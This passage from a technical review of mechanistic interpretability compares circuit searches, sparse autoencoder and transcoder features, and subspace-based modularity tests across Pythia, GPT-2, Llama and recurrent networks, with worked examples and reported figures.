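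Three searches for each of five conditions in each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits. The table shows the average overlap between circuits and how often the circuits gave the right word.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
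| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from different bands overlapped reliably less than circuits from the same band, and rare words usually had larger circuits. In the largest model, however, two searches on the same band differed almost as much as searches on different bands, and the circuits worked nearly as well on other bands as on their own. Someone who compared only the connections might therefore wrongly conclude that larger models use increasingly separate routes for rare and common words.

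The averages don't show that transfer was asymmetric. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands were correct on 92% of prompts with more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands were correct on only 72% of prompts with rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the size of the circuits. Rare words may need some extra support, but that wouldn't mean the model has two separate mechanisms, because the rare-word circuits work on both kinds of word.

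### The core that most circuits share

The connections found in all five conditions retained 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding connections found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70M parameters. Redundancy could explain this. Suppose parts A and B can each perform the same function, and the search keeps A in three conditions and B in the other two. Neither part would be in all five circuits, but A would be in most of them and would be enough for the task.

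This core contains the standard copying mechanism. In the 1.4B model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of induction heads had connections that every condition shared. Connections found in only one condition achieved 0% accuracy on their own, and only about 1% of them recurred in all three searches.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that adding a band's own connections to the strict core helped other bands 81% to 97% as much as it helped that band. But the gains match the entire gap between the strict core and the full circuit in all five models, so the added connections probably included many that several bands share. We can therefore learn little from the result about connections unique to one band.

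Removing a circuit from the model reduced accuracy to below 0.5% in every case. If the model had two complete and independent copying circuits, removing one would have left the other working. The redundancy therefore seems to lie mostly in the connections around an essential core. Pythia differs from the XOR networks of Méloux and colleagues only in what we can establish, since nobody can list all of its circuits.

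To test whether the bands use the same internal format, Bayat Makou and colleagues inserted the residual stream vector from the end of one prompt into a prompt from another band. In the models larger than 70M parameters, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time. The rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band. But the swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in the 410M model, where the vector may contain little more than the chosen answer, so the result is weaker evidence that the model found the answer in the same way.

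The search and transfer analyses were repeated on subject–verb agreement, with 75 more circuits. Circuits again transferred well between bands, and the connections found in most conditions recovered nearly all the accuracy. Rare words didn't consistently have larger circuits this time, and the asymmetry in transfer reversed in four of the five models.

A copying circuit's small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on its own condition remains unexplained. The advantage disappeared when Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced missing activity with zeros, but this also reduced the larger models to near-zero accuracy, which left little difference to detect. They acknowledge that their tests could miss small advantages, and that they used only one model family and varied only word frequency. Their main search kept or deleted each connection at all positions in the text at once. They didn't look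 at features inside components, so the circuits for two word-frequency bands could still use different features in the same head.

They mention three explanations for the different circuits: noise in the search, several minimal circuits that pass the same tests, and independent pathways in the model. Their results directly support the first two. To show the third, they would have to ablate several circuits together.

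### Keeping connections or whole components

These results depend on how we test a circuit. Suppose a head has 50 outgoing connections and the search selects two. Edge-level evaluation keeps only those two, while source-level evaluation keeps all 50 because the head is the source of at least one connection in the circuit.

For the connections shared by all five conditions, source-level accuracy was higher than edge-level accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest Pythia model and by 85 in the largest. Source-level evaluation can therefore make a very incomplete set of connections look like an almost complete circuit. It also hides redundancy, because it restores alternative routes that the search deleted.

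Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend edge-level evaluation as the main measure, which makes sense for claims about connections. Keeping everything a set of heads sends out is a reasonable way to test whether those heads form a unit, but the score then applies to the heads and all their outgoing connections, not to the smaller set of connections that the search selected.

### A control with two real mechanisms

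The circuits may have transferred between bands only because the test was too lenient. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers to follow two rules. The models had to copy a word from the prompt after one cue, and ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table after the other.

Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating attention heads in layers 1 to 3 impaired copying but not the table rule, and ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. This double dissociation established, before the circuit search began, that the two rules relied on different parts of the model.

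The search then found the expected pattern, with an average overlap of 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Circuits scored 99.9% on their own rule and 57.7% on the other. Guessing would score about 50%, because each test compared the answers given by the two rules.

The transfer test can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when one relies on attention and the other on MLP blocks. This is an easy case, and six of the seven models were selected because their rules were clearly separate. Bayat Makou and colleagues caution that the test might not detect competing mechanisms that develop naturally in a large model.

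### Different heads that reduce the same mistake

The copying experiment held the task fixed, whereas Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, varied the kind of fact in the prompt. Putting "The capital of Japan is Tokyo." before "The capital of China is" makes a model more likely to wrongly answer "Tokyo". Earlier researchers had found attention heads whose removal reduces this error, and argued that these heads were mostly specific to one kind of fact.

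Zheng and Shi searched Llama-3.1-8B separately for each of 19 relations, such as a country's capital, an object's colour or the whole to which a part belongs. They trained a mask to find heads whose removal restored the model's preference for the right answer, and kept the top 80. They measured success by

recovery = gain from removing the heads / loss caused by the misleading sentence

If the misleading sentence lowers the right answer's lead by 2 points and removing the heads restores 1 point, the recovery is 0.5. A recovery above 1 means that removing the heads raises the lead above its original value.

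Searches on individual relations returned different heads, but a search on a mixture of relations found 80 heads that worked across all of them. Their average recovery was 1.46, compared with 1.40 for heads found by searching on the tested relation itself. On average, 33 of the 80 heads were also in the set found for a single relation, whereas random sets would share about six.

Zheng and Shi also emphasise that 75 of the 80 shared heads appeared in at least one of the separate sets. This is less impressive because 19 random sets of 80 from the model's 1,024 heads would include about 63 of the shared heads. The heads selected most often across the separate searches provide better evidence. The top 80 had a recovery of 1.35, compared with 0.08 for rarely selected heads.

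The relation used to find the heads still made a difference. Compared with the average set of heads tested on the same relation, heads found on that relation scored 0.51 higher, heads found on related relations scored 0.07 higher, and heads found on unrelated ones scored 0.05 lower. The shared heads therefore don't explain everything that the separate searches found.

Zheng and Shi next divided the heads into non-overlapping groups: heads shared by all relations, additional heads for a family of relations, and additional heads for one relation. They removed these groups in different combinations. The gains were roughly additive, and allowing for interactions raised the explained variance only from 57.2% to 57.8%. If the groups were mostly backups for one another, we'd expect larger interactions, although opposite interactions in different relations could cancel in the average.

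Removing the shared heads also interfered less with ordinary fact completion than removing the heads found for a single relation. A search on one relation may mix heads that copy misleading words with heads that help retrieve that kind of fact. Zheng and Shi limited the tests to single-token answers and to cases where the extra sentence did some harm. They note that removing heads doesn't show what algorithm those heads implement.

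### One fact in several tasks

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) ask whether a model uses the same parameters for a fact when it answers an open question, fills in a blank, chooses from several options or judges whether a statement is true. They argue for a real separation between these tasks, where we might expect shared parameters.

For each combination of a fact and a task, they trained a mask over attention heads and MLP neurons to meet several requirements:

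- Removing the selected parts should make the model fail on that fact in that task.
- Restoring their activity should recover the answer after placeholders replace the name in the question.
- Neither intervention should have much effect on other facts in the same task, or on the same fact in other tasks.
- The set should be small.

They applied this in OLMo-2-7B to the official languages of countries. Removing the selected parts reduced accuracy on the chosen fact and task by between 29% and 89%, but reduced it on other tasks or facts by at most 8%. Restoring the activity recovered between 69% and 102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholders.

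The masks for different tasks had no parts in common because the training procedure excluded any part that an earlier mask had used. The important finding is that such selective sets exist. Interchangeable copies of a fact can't explain this, because removing one copy would leave the others available to every task.

The model still may not store the whole fact separately for each task, since a shared store could feed several task-specific routes. The training penalty would make the mask less likely to include that store, because removing it would harm every task. The restoration test wouldn't reveal it either, because the restored activity comes from a run on the original question, in which the model may already have used the store. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that their masks may miss other contributing parts and that they don't know how many sets of parameters encode each fact.

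They also tracked 230 facts through 105 training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, which gave evidence that doesn't depend on masks. Once the model could retrieve a fact in one task and was competent at another, they expected it to retrieve the fact there too. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could test, it didn't. This shows that learning a fact in one form often doesn't make it available in another, but the difficulty could lie in retrieving the fact rather than storing it.

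The separation also depends on how the model answers. Elhelo and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B on tasks about which country a landmark is in. Removing a task's own components lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by 12% to 30% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Removing the most damaging set from another task lowered accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11% to 31% with reasoning. Sets of components that look separate when the model answers directly can therefore support the same answer when it reasons first.

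### Testing whether circuits are separate units

Two circuits with different structures aren't necessarily separate functional units, because noisy searches and interchangeable routes also produce structural differences. To support the claim that they are separate, we need evidence that neither a noisy search nor interchangeable routes would produce.

Repeated searches on one task show how much circuits vary when the function stays the same. Circuits for different rules in the two-rule models differed far more than circuits from repeated searches, while circuits for different frequency bands in the largest Pythia model differed barely more. But agreement between searches doesn't prove that there is only one route. If either A or B is enough, a search that always tries to delete A first will keep B every time. Keeping only what most searches find can also fail. If five searches find route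 A twice, B twice and C once, no route has a majority, although each would be enough.

In transfer tests, failure in both directions is better evidence that two circuits are separate than low overlap is, although a single missing connection or the choice of replacement values can also cause the failure. Success can also be misleading, because circuits {A} and {B} could both transfer perfectly while computing the answer in different ways.

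Joint ablation helps to show whether different circuits are real alternatives. Suppose we find two circuits, X and Y, for one task. We can separately test the effects of removing the parts found only in X, the parts found only in Y, and both sets together. If only the joint removal does much harm, the two sets probably back each other up. If none of the three removals does much harm, the differences between the circuits may be noise, or there may be a third route. Each result needs a comparison with the effect of removing random sets of the same size.

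The same experiment should include other tasks and other ways of answering. There are soon too many combinations to test individually, which is one reason some methods for decomposing weights include many combinations of ablations in their training objective.

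## Splitting shared parts into features of activity

Ablating two attention heads together can show whether they back each other up, but not whether one of them has several functions. To learn that, we have to separate the different signals in a single head's output. Evidence from individual heads shows why researchers need a tool for this, and sparse autoencoders are the most common one.

### Heads with several jobs

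In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied heads that turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". To see what else such a head does, they ran Pythia-1.4B on 128 passages of ordinary text, replaced one head's direct contribution to the output with its average, and looked for where the model's predictions got worse. Supplying the next item in a sequence accounted for 38% of the head's benefit. The head also completed acronyms, for example by supplying "AP" after "access points (".

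Incrementing a month and incrementing a number may be the same operation. Gould and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find directions in the head's input that are shared by numbers ending in the same digit. "2", "32", "February" and "second" all share one such direction. When the researchers took the input for "fifth", subtracted the direction for 5 and added the one for 7, the head favoured "eighth". If the new digit was larger than the old one, such swaps worked in 53% of cases for months and 89% for the numbers 20 to 29. The swaps failed for days and letters. The head therefore seems to reuse one operation for several kinds of sequence, though not in exactly the same way for all of them, and to have a separate operation for acronyms.

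Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, surveyed all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small. For each head, they inspected the ten features it contributes to most. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimated that about 90% of the heads do at least two tasks. The estimate is rough because it depends on human judgement of which features are related, and ten features may be too few to reveal a pattern that unites them.

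They checked one case without the autoencoder. The features of head 2 in layer 10 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and predicts the random-looking base64 text at the end of some web addresses. When they ablated each head in layer 10 in turn, head 2 had the largest effect on both tasks. That confirms that both tasks need the head, but ablating the whole head can't show whether it uses different directions for each.

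### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder has two steps. The encoder turns a layer's activity x into a list of feature strengths f, most of which are zero. The decoder then multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the directions, and together they form the dictionary. Training adjusts all these weights to minimise

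loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (sum of the strengths in f)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second favours explanations that use few features. A larger λ gives sparser explanations but worse reconstructions.

The earlier example of superposition, with three features in two neurons, shows what the second term does. The directions were A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the autoencoder has learned these directions and B is present at strength 2, which makes the activity (−1, 1.74). Projecting the activity onto the three directions gives −1, 2 and −1, and ReLU leaves strengths of 0, 2 and 0. The reconstruction is exact, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.2.

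But the three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 1, 3 and 1 would reconstruct the activity equally well. Their loss is 0.5, and we prefer the one-feature explanation only because of the sparsity term. We can now ablate B by setting its strength to zero. This changes nothing on inputs where only A or only C is present, whereas ablating either neuron would damage more than one feature.

The encoder separates features less cleanly when they occur together. If A and B are both present at strength 1, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and the encoder gives each a strength of only 0.5. The penalty also pushes strengths below their true values. Newer designs try to avoid this. TopK autoencoders, for example, drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input.

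Kissane and colleagues trained one autoencoder per layer on the outputs of all the layer's heads, placed end to end in one long vector. Each feature's direction therefore has one slice per head, and they scored a head's share of a feature by

share = length of the head's slice / total length of all the slices

If a layer has three heads and the slices have lengths 0.8, 0.6 and 0, the shares are 57%, 43% and 0%. The feature belongs to two heads, each of which may also write other features, so features and heads need not match one-to-one.

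These features can also reveal differences between components that seem redundant. GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in layer 5, which both continue repeated text. Their features suggested that head 1 mainly handles repeats of at least two tokens, while head 5 also handles shorter ones. To test this, Kissane and colleagues shortened the repeats to a single token. Head 1's average attention to the token it should copy fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5's was still 0.43. The heads therefore aren't interchangeable on short repeats, though they may be able to substitute for each other on long ones.

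However, the dictionaries' features missed some of what the heads do. Putting the reconstructions back into GPT-2 Small recovered between 76% and 99% of the predictive performance lost by zeroing the layer's attention output.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Autoencoder features show what a layer represents, but not how the next MLP block computes with it. A transcoder is a similar network that takes an MLP block's input and predicts its output, so that its features can stand in for the block's neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones:

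a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a₁ + D_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ contains the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices. JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training penalises prediction errors and dense activity, as in an autoencoder.

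With transcoders in place of the MLP blocks, Ameisen and colleagues can trace a model's answer to one prompt as an attribution graph. The nodes include the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible outputs. An edge from feature s to feature t has the value

A = a_s × w

where a_s is the strength of s and w is the weight of the connection from s to t. Suppose three features have strengths 2, 1 and 4, and their connections to t have weights 0.5, 1 and −0.25. The edges are 1, 1 and −1, so t receives a total of 1 and becomes active if its threshold is lower than that.

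The edges add up like this because Ameisen and colleagues hold the model's attention patterns fixed. A graph can therefore show what information a head moved, but not why the head attended where it did. The researchers also include whatever the transcoder failed to predict as separate error nodes, so the outputs match the original model's exactly.

This match is not evidence that the mechanisms are the same. Without the corrections, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model gave the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, all chosen because the original got them right but with less than 80% confidence. The transcoder may also compute the same output differently, which is one reason to split the original weights instead. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed the strengths of features in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The results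 generally agreed in direction and pattern, with some exceptions.

### Grouping features into larger nodes

One of their examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model continues with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that favour the right letter in the right position, and these activate features for saying "DAG". Other features represent that the text is in the middle of an acronym. "National" has little effect in the graph, perhaps because it mainly influences where the heads attend.

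The graph behind this account is much larger. Ameisen and colleagues prune each graph to the nodes and edges that matter most, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges can still remain, so researchers make the graph readable by grouping similar features by hand into larger nodes, often called supernodes, such as one for "Digital". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

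Splitting heads and neurons into features produces pieces that are too small, so someone still has to decide which pieces belong together, which is the question the features were meant to answer. As with the neurons that Lange and colleagues studied, grouping features by what activates them can give a different result from grouping them by their effects. For example, two features might both respond to "Digital", but one raises the score of "D" and the other raises the scores of words about technology. The right grouping may also change with the prompt, since the second feature might have no effect in an acronym but a large effect in an article about computers.

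*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (2026) automates this step by giving descriptions of the features to a language model, which sorts the features into groups. On a task about capitals that requires an intermediate fact, the model produced a group for that fact in 97 of 100 prompts. By automated measures, the groups were as interpretable as those made by people. Automation makes the work faster, but this method groups features by their descriptions, and two features with similar descriptions may have different effects. Before treating a group as a functional unit, we should also ablate its features separately and together, on prompts other than the one the group came from.

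### Splitting and merging in larger dictionaries

The researcher also chooses how many features the dictionary has, and in a larger dictionary one feature can split into several narrower ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) mentions a feature for base64 text that became three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text.

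Features can also merge as a dictionary grows, so a larger dictionary is not always just a more detailed version of a smaller one. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each by its own direction. A dictionary of six features can describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square", while a dictionary of nine can have a feature for every combination, including "blue square". If the directions are at right angles and both properties have strength 1, the two separate features have a total strength of 2, but the combined feature needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41, to give the same reconstruction. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the combined feature, even if the network always handles colour and shape separately.

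Leask and colleagues asked whether the features of any dictionary are canonical, which they define as unique, complete and atomic. They tested completeness by stitching, which means inserting features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. An inserted feature corrects an error if the smaller dictionary had missed what it represents. If the smaller dictionary already represents it at its full strength of 1, the insertion raises the strength to 2 and makes the reconstruction worse. Testing every combination would take too long, so they compared the features' directions instead. For GPT-2 Small, they classed a feature as new if its cosine with every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

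Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. Adding new features improved the reconstruction on average at each step from 768 features up to 12,288, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. This doesn't prove that every dictionary must be incomplete, but the error was still falling at 98,304 features, the largest size trained for GPT-2, so there was no sign that even that dictionary was complete.

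One way to test whether features are atomic is to train a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first. In one experiment, the meta-SAE had to rebuild 49,152 feature directions from 2,304 more basic ones, using four on average for each. It rebuilt the feature for Albert Einstein from directions that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with "E". The basic directions resembled the features of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size, which suggests that some features in large autoencoders are combinations of features from smaller ones. Given descriptions of the basic directions that make up a feature, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

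Leask and colleagues conclude that the features are not atomic. This is right if "atomic" means that a direction can't be approximated by a few more basic ones. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the components may leave out something specific to Einstein. Dividing a direction also doesn't show that the network uses the parts separately. If a later neuron responds to Einstein and to no other German scientist, the combination has its own function and could reasonably be called a unit. If later layers only ever use "German" and "scientist" separately, the Einstein feature may exist only because it makes the description shorter. We need to intervene on later computations to tell these cases apart.

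### Features that change with the random seed

Uniqueness is easier to test, because we can retrain an autoencoder from different starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with identical data in the same order. They paired the features of the two dictionaries one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared in a dictionary of about 33,000 for Pythia-160M, and 30% in one of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. When they trained the Pythia dictionary with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in one dictionary still appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear interpretations, so a clear interpretation doesn't show that a feature will recur.

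To see which features recur, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, differing only in their seeds, on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one dictionary, they calculated the fraction of the other 95 dictionaries that had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. They called a feature stable if this fraction was at least 95%, and unstable if it was at most 5%. The fraction averaged about 75%, higher than in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, but the dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule was less strict.

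The results depend on the type of autoencoder:

| Type | Features active per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Longer training reduced the share of TopK features that were unstable, but that share levelled off at about 8%. The ReLU dictionary was the most reproducible and had the worst reconstructions. Its stability alone doesn't make its features more correct, since a method can produce the same error with every seed.

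In the TopK dictionaries, unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones, and more often responded to fragments of words, capitals or punctuation. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often, still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different seeds lie in much the same subspace, even though the individual directions differ. For example, if a network's activity varies within a plane, we can describe the point (1, 1) as (1, 0) plus (0, 1), or as 1.41 times the single direction (0.71, 0.71). Two autoencoders could therefore learn different directions and still cover the same plane.

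They tested this explanation on artificial data with 32 dimensions and 100 known features. Eighty of the features could point in any direction, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The features the autoencoders learned for the plane recurred across seeds only about a quarter of the time and matched the true ones poorly.

The case is less clear for GPT-2, where the unstable features effectively take up about 60% of the layer's dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a vector's squared length on average, so some agreement between seeds is expected by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues claim only that shared subspaces are one mechanism that can produce instability, and say they haven't shown that it explains every unstable feature.

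A further control supports using stability as a check. When autoencoders were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

### Choosing a dictionary to suit the purpose

Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers try several dictionary sizes and use whichever works best for the task. Paulo and Belrose likewise regard the features as a useful way to divide up activity, not a list of what the model truly uses. This pragmatic view is reasonable when researchers can test whether the features serve their purpose. For example, someone who wants to remove a function can ablate the chosen features and check on new prompts that the function is gone and others remain. If different features from another dictionary pass the same test, either set is suitable. Li and Subramani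 found that circuits of features were about as specific as circuits of neurons.

Dictionaries with very different features can perform similarly. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5 million to 500 million tokens. Those trained on the least data reconstructed activity almost as well as the largest run, but only 2% of their features strictly matched features from that run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. No amount of data was best for every purpose. Results on selectively removing knowledge varied especially widely with the amount of data, the type of autoencoder and the sparsity.

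Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, two dictionaries will agree if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique. The proof assumes uniqueness, so it isn't evidence that a unique set of features exists.

The pragmatic view is less useful to someone who needs a complete list of features. Some researchers had hoped to list all of a model's features to verify, for example, that it will never lie. A dictionary that works well for steering a model could still lack a feature that matters for that check. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't tell us which dictionary size to use for a given task, and we have no way to choose if the task has no clear test.

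Dictionary size affects measures of reuse in the same way as the choice between blocks and neurons. If one task uses the digits in base64 text and another uses the letters, the tasks share a feature in the small dictionary but not in the large one. Dictionaries that differ only in their seed can also give different results, and as with the rival explanations of the XOR networks, we can't attribute this to a difference in purpose.

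Claims about which tasks share a unit would be safer if the analysis were repeated with several seeds and sizes. Gerasimov and colleagues partly reduced the dependence on seeds by pooling features from many autoencoders, keeping those that recurred most often, and briefly training the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features. Where individual directions change between runs but the subspace they span stays the same, the subspace is the better candidate for a functional unit.

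## Finding task subspaces that cross neuron boundaries

If a subspace can be a better candidate for a functional unit than individual features, it makes sense to look for subspaces directly. Such a unit would be a set of directions in a layer's activity that one task depends on and another doesn't, even if every neuron contributes to both tasks.

### Two functions on two neurons

Suppose a layer of two neurons carries function A on the direction (1, 1) and function B on the direction (1, −1). If a and b are the current values of the two functions, the neurons' activity is (a + b, a − b). Later layers recover a as half the sum of the two neurons and b as half their difference. The table shows what they recover after different ablations when a = 3 and b = 1.

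| Removed | Remaining activity | Recovered a | Recovered b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (4, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| First neuron | (0, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| Second neuron | (4, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| The axis (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| The axis (1, −1) | (3, 3) | 3 | 0 |

Removing either neuron damages both functions, while removing one of the rotated axes damages only one function. Someone who ablated only neurons would find no double dissociation and might conclude that the layer has no separate units, although it has two.

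A rotation is enough here because the two directions are at right angles. Suppose instead that A lies on (1, 0) and B on (1, 1), so the activity is (a + b, b). Later layers recover b from the second neuron, and a by subtracting the second neuron from the first. We have to subtract a multiple of (1, 0) to remove A without changing B, and a multiple of (1, 1) to remove B without changing A. These directions are 45 degrees apart, so no rotation can give each its own axis. But we can switch to the coordinates (first neuron − second neuron, second neuron), which equal a and b, set one to zero, and switch back.

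### Three nested levels

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, use these distinctions to define three levels of modularity. They multiply a layer's activity h by a matrix Q and divide the result into three blocks:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_res)

The first block is for task A, the second is for task B, and the third holds everything else. To ablate a block, they set it to zero and multiply by Q⁻¹ to return to the original neurons. The levels differ in what Q can do:

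- At the unit level, Q can only reorder the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
- At the orthogonal level, Q can rotate or reflect the activity, which preserves all lengths and angles.
- At the linear level, Q can be any invertible matrix whose condition number is below a chosen limit. The condition number is the most that Q stretches any vector divided by the least.

Each level includes the one before it. The limit at the linear level excludes maps that separate two functions only by enormous stretching. The map in the second example has a condition number of about 2.6. If B lay on (1, 0.01), almost the same direction as A, the condition number would be about 200, and recovering b would multiply any noise in the second neuron by 100.

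A unit at the linear level is harder to describe than one at the orthogonal level. After a rotation, we read and remove a function along the same direction. In the second example, we read a along (1, −1) but remove it along (1, 0). The correct direction for reading A depends on B's direction, so we can't define one unit without considering the others.

A map of this kind can't separate more features than the layer has dimensions, whereas a sparse autoencoder can. Saha and colleagues instead ask whether whole tasks occupy subspaces that fit in the same layer without overlapping.

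### Training the maps

For recurrent networks with known tasks, Saha and colleagues train Q together with two linear readouts, f_A and f_B, to minimise

loss = error of f_A(z_A) on task A + error of f_B(z_B) on task B + penalty

The penalty keeps Q within its level. The objective favours blocks that contain enough information to do their own tasks. It doesn't directly penalise a block that also contains information about the other task, so the later ablations are a further test. But the ablations aren't completely independent of training, because the researchers regularly saved versions of Q and kept the one that scored best on a rough measure of selective damage.

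For published vision and language models, they use contrastive training. A photograph of a cat and an impressionist version of the same photograph should have similar activity in the content block. In the style block, the impressionist cat should instead resemble other scenes in the same style. For each image or sentence and each block, the loss is

−log(e^(s⁺/τ) / Σ e^(s⁻/τ))

where s⁺ is the similarity to its match, the s⁻ are the similarities to the other items, and τ is a constant. The loss falls as the match becomes more similar than the others.

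### The double dissociation index

To score the ablations in recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues define a double dissociation index:

DDI = max(min(T_A, T_B) − max(C_A, C_B), 0)

T_A is the drop in accuracy on task A after removing A's own block, and C_A is the drop on task A after removing B's block. T_B and C_B are the corresponding drops for task B. The index is the smaller intended effect (T_A or T_B) minus the larger side effect (C_A or C_B).

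One of their experiments used a task in which a network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal that specifies which of the two to report. They trained ten tanh networks with 256 neurons each. The average accuracies were as follows:

| Removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
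| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the side effects are 2.6 and 3.6 points. These averages give an index of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Guessing gets half the answers right, so accuracy can drop by only about 37 points even when a network loses a function completely. The index is therefore three quarters of the most we could expect, and we shouldn't compare it directly with an index from a task that is harder to guess.

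Neither reordering nor rotation gave an index much above zero in these networks, whether the blocks had 2 dimensions or 50, but the linear level reached 0.28 with 15 dimensions for each task. The two tasks therefore seem to resemble the second example, whose directions are separate but not at right angles. The last row of the table shows that the remaining dimensions also matter, about equally for both tasks, so the two blocks don't contain everything the tasks depend on.

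Saha and colleagues also found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence and another for colour. These directions explained about 77% of the variance in the evidence, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Reading a quantity from a direction therefore doesn't show that the network depends on that direction.

### Separate tasks in tanh networks

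The main experiment with recurrent networks used 11 of Guangyu Robert Yang's cognitive tasks. Saha and colleagues focused on two that should have little in common. Anti requires a response in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and DM1 requires reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Saha and colleagues compared networks using softplus activations, a smooth version of ReLU, with networks using tanh.

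Measured by task variance, 74% of neurons in the softplus network were specialised for one of these tasks, but only 30% in the tanh network. The double dissociation indices were:

| Level | Softplus | tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The unit-level figures come from ranking neurons by task variance. Searching for a better assignment of neurons raised the tanh index only to 0.08. The tanh network therefore has subspaces that matter selectively to each task, but neither method found comparable sets of neurons. This agrees with Driscoll and colleagues' explanation for the missing clusters in tanh networks, at least for these two tasks.

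We should interpret the differences between levels carefully. Every rotation is an invertible map with a condition number of 1, so the best linear map can't score lower than the best rotation. The fall from 0.73 to 0.70 in the softplus network must therefore come from the optimisation or from measurement error. Saha and colleagues started the linear search from the best rotation they had found. They argue that saving the best version of Q guarantees that a more flexible level never does worse, but this holds only for the rough measure they used for saving, which ignores side effects. They tested each ablation on 500 trials per task, so each accuracy has a random error of about two percentage points.

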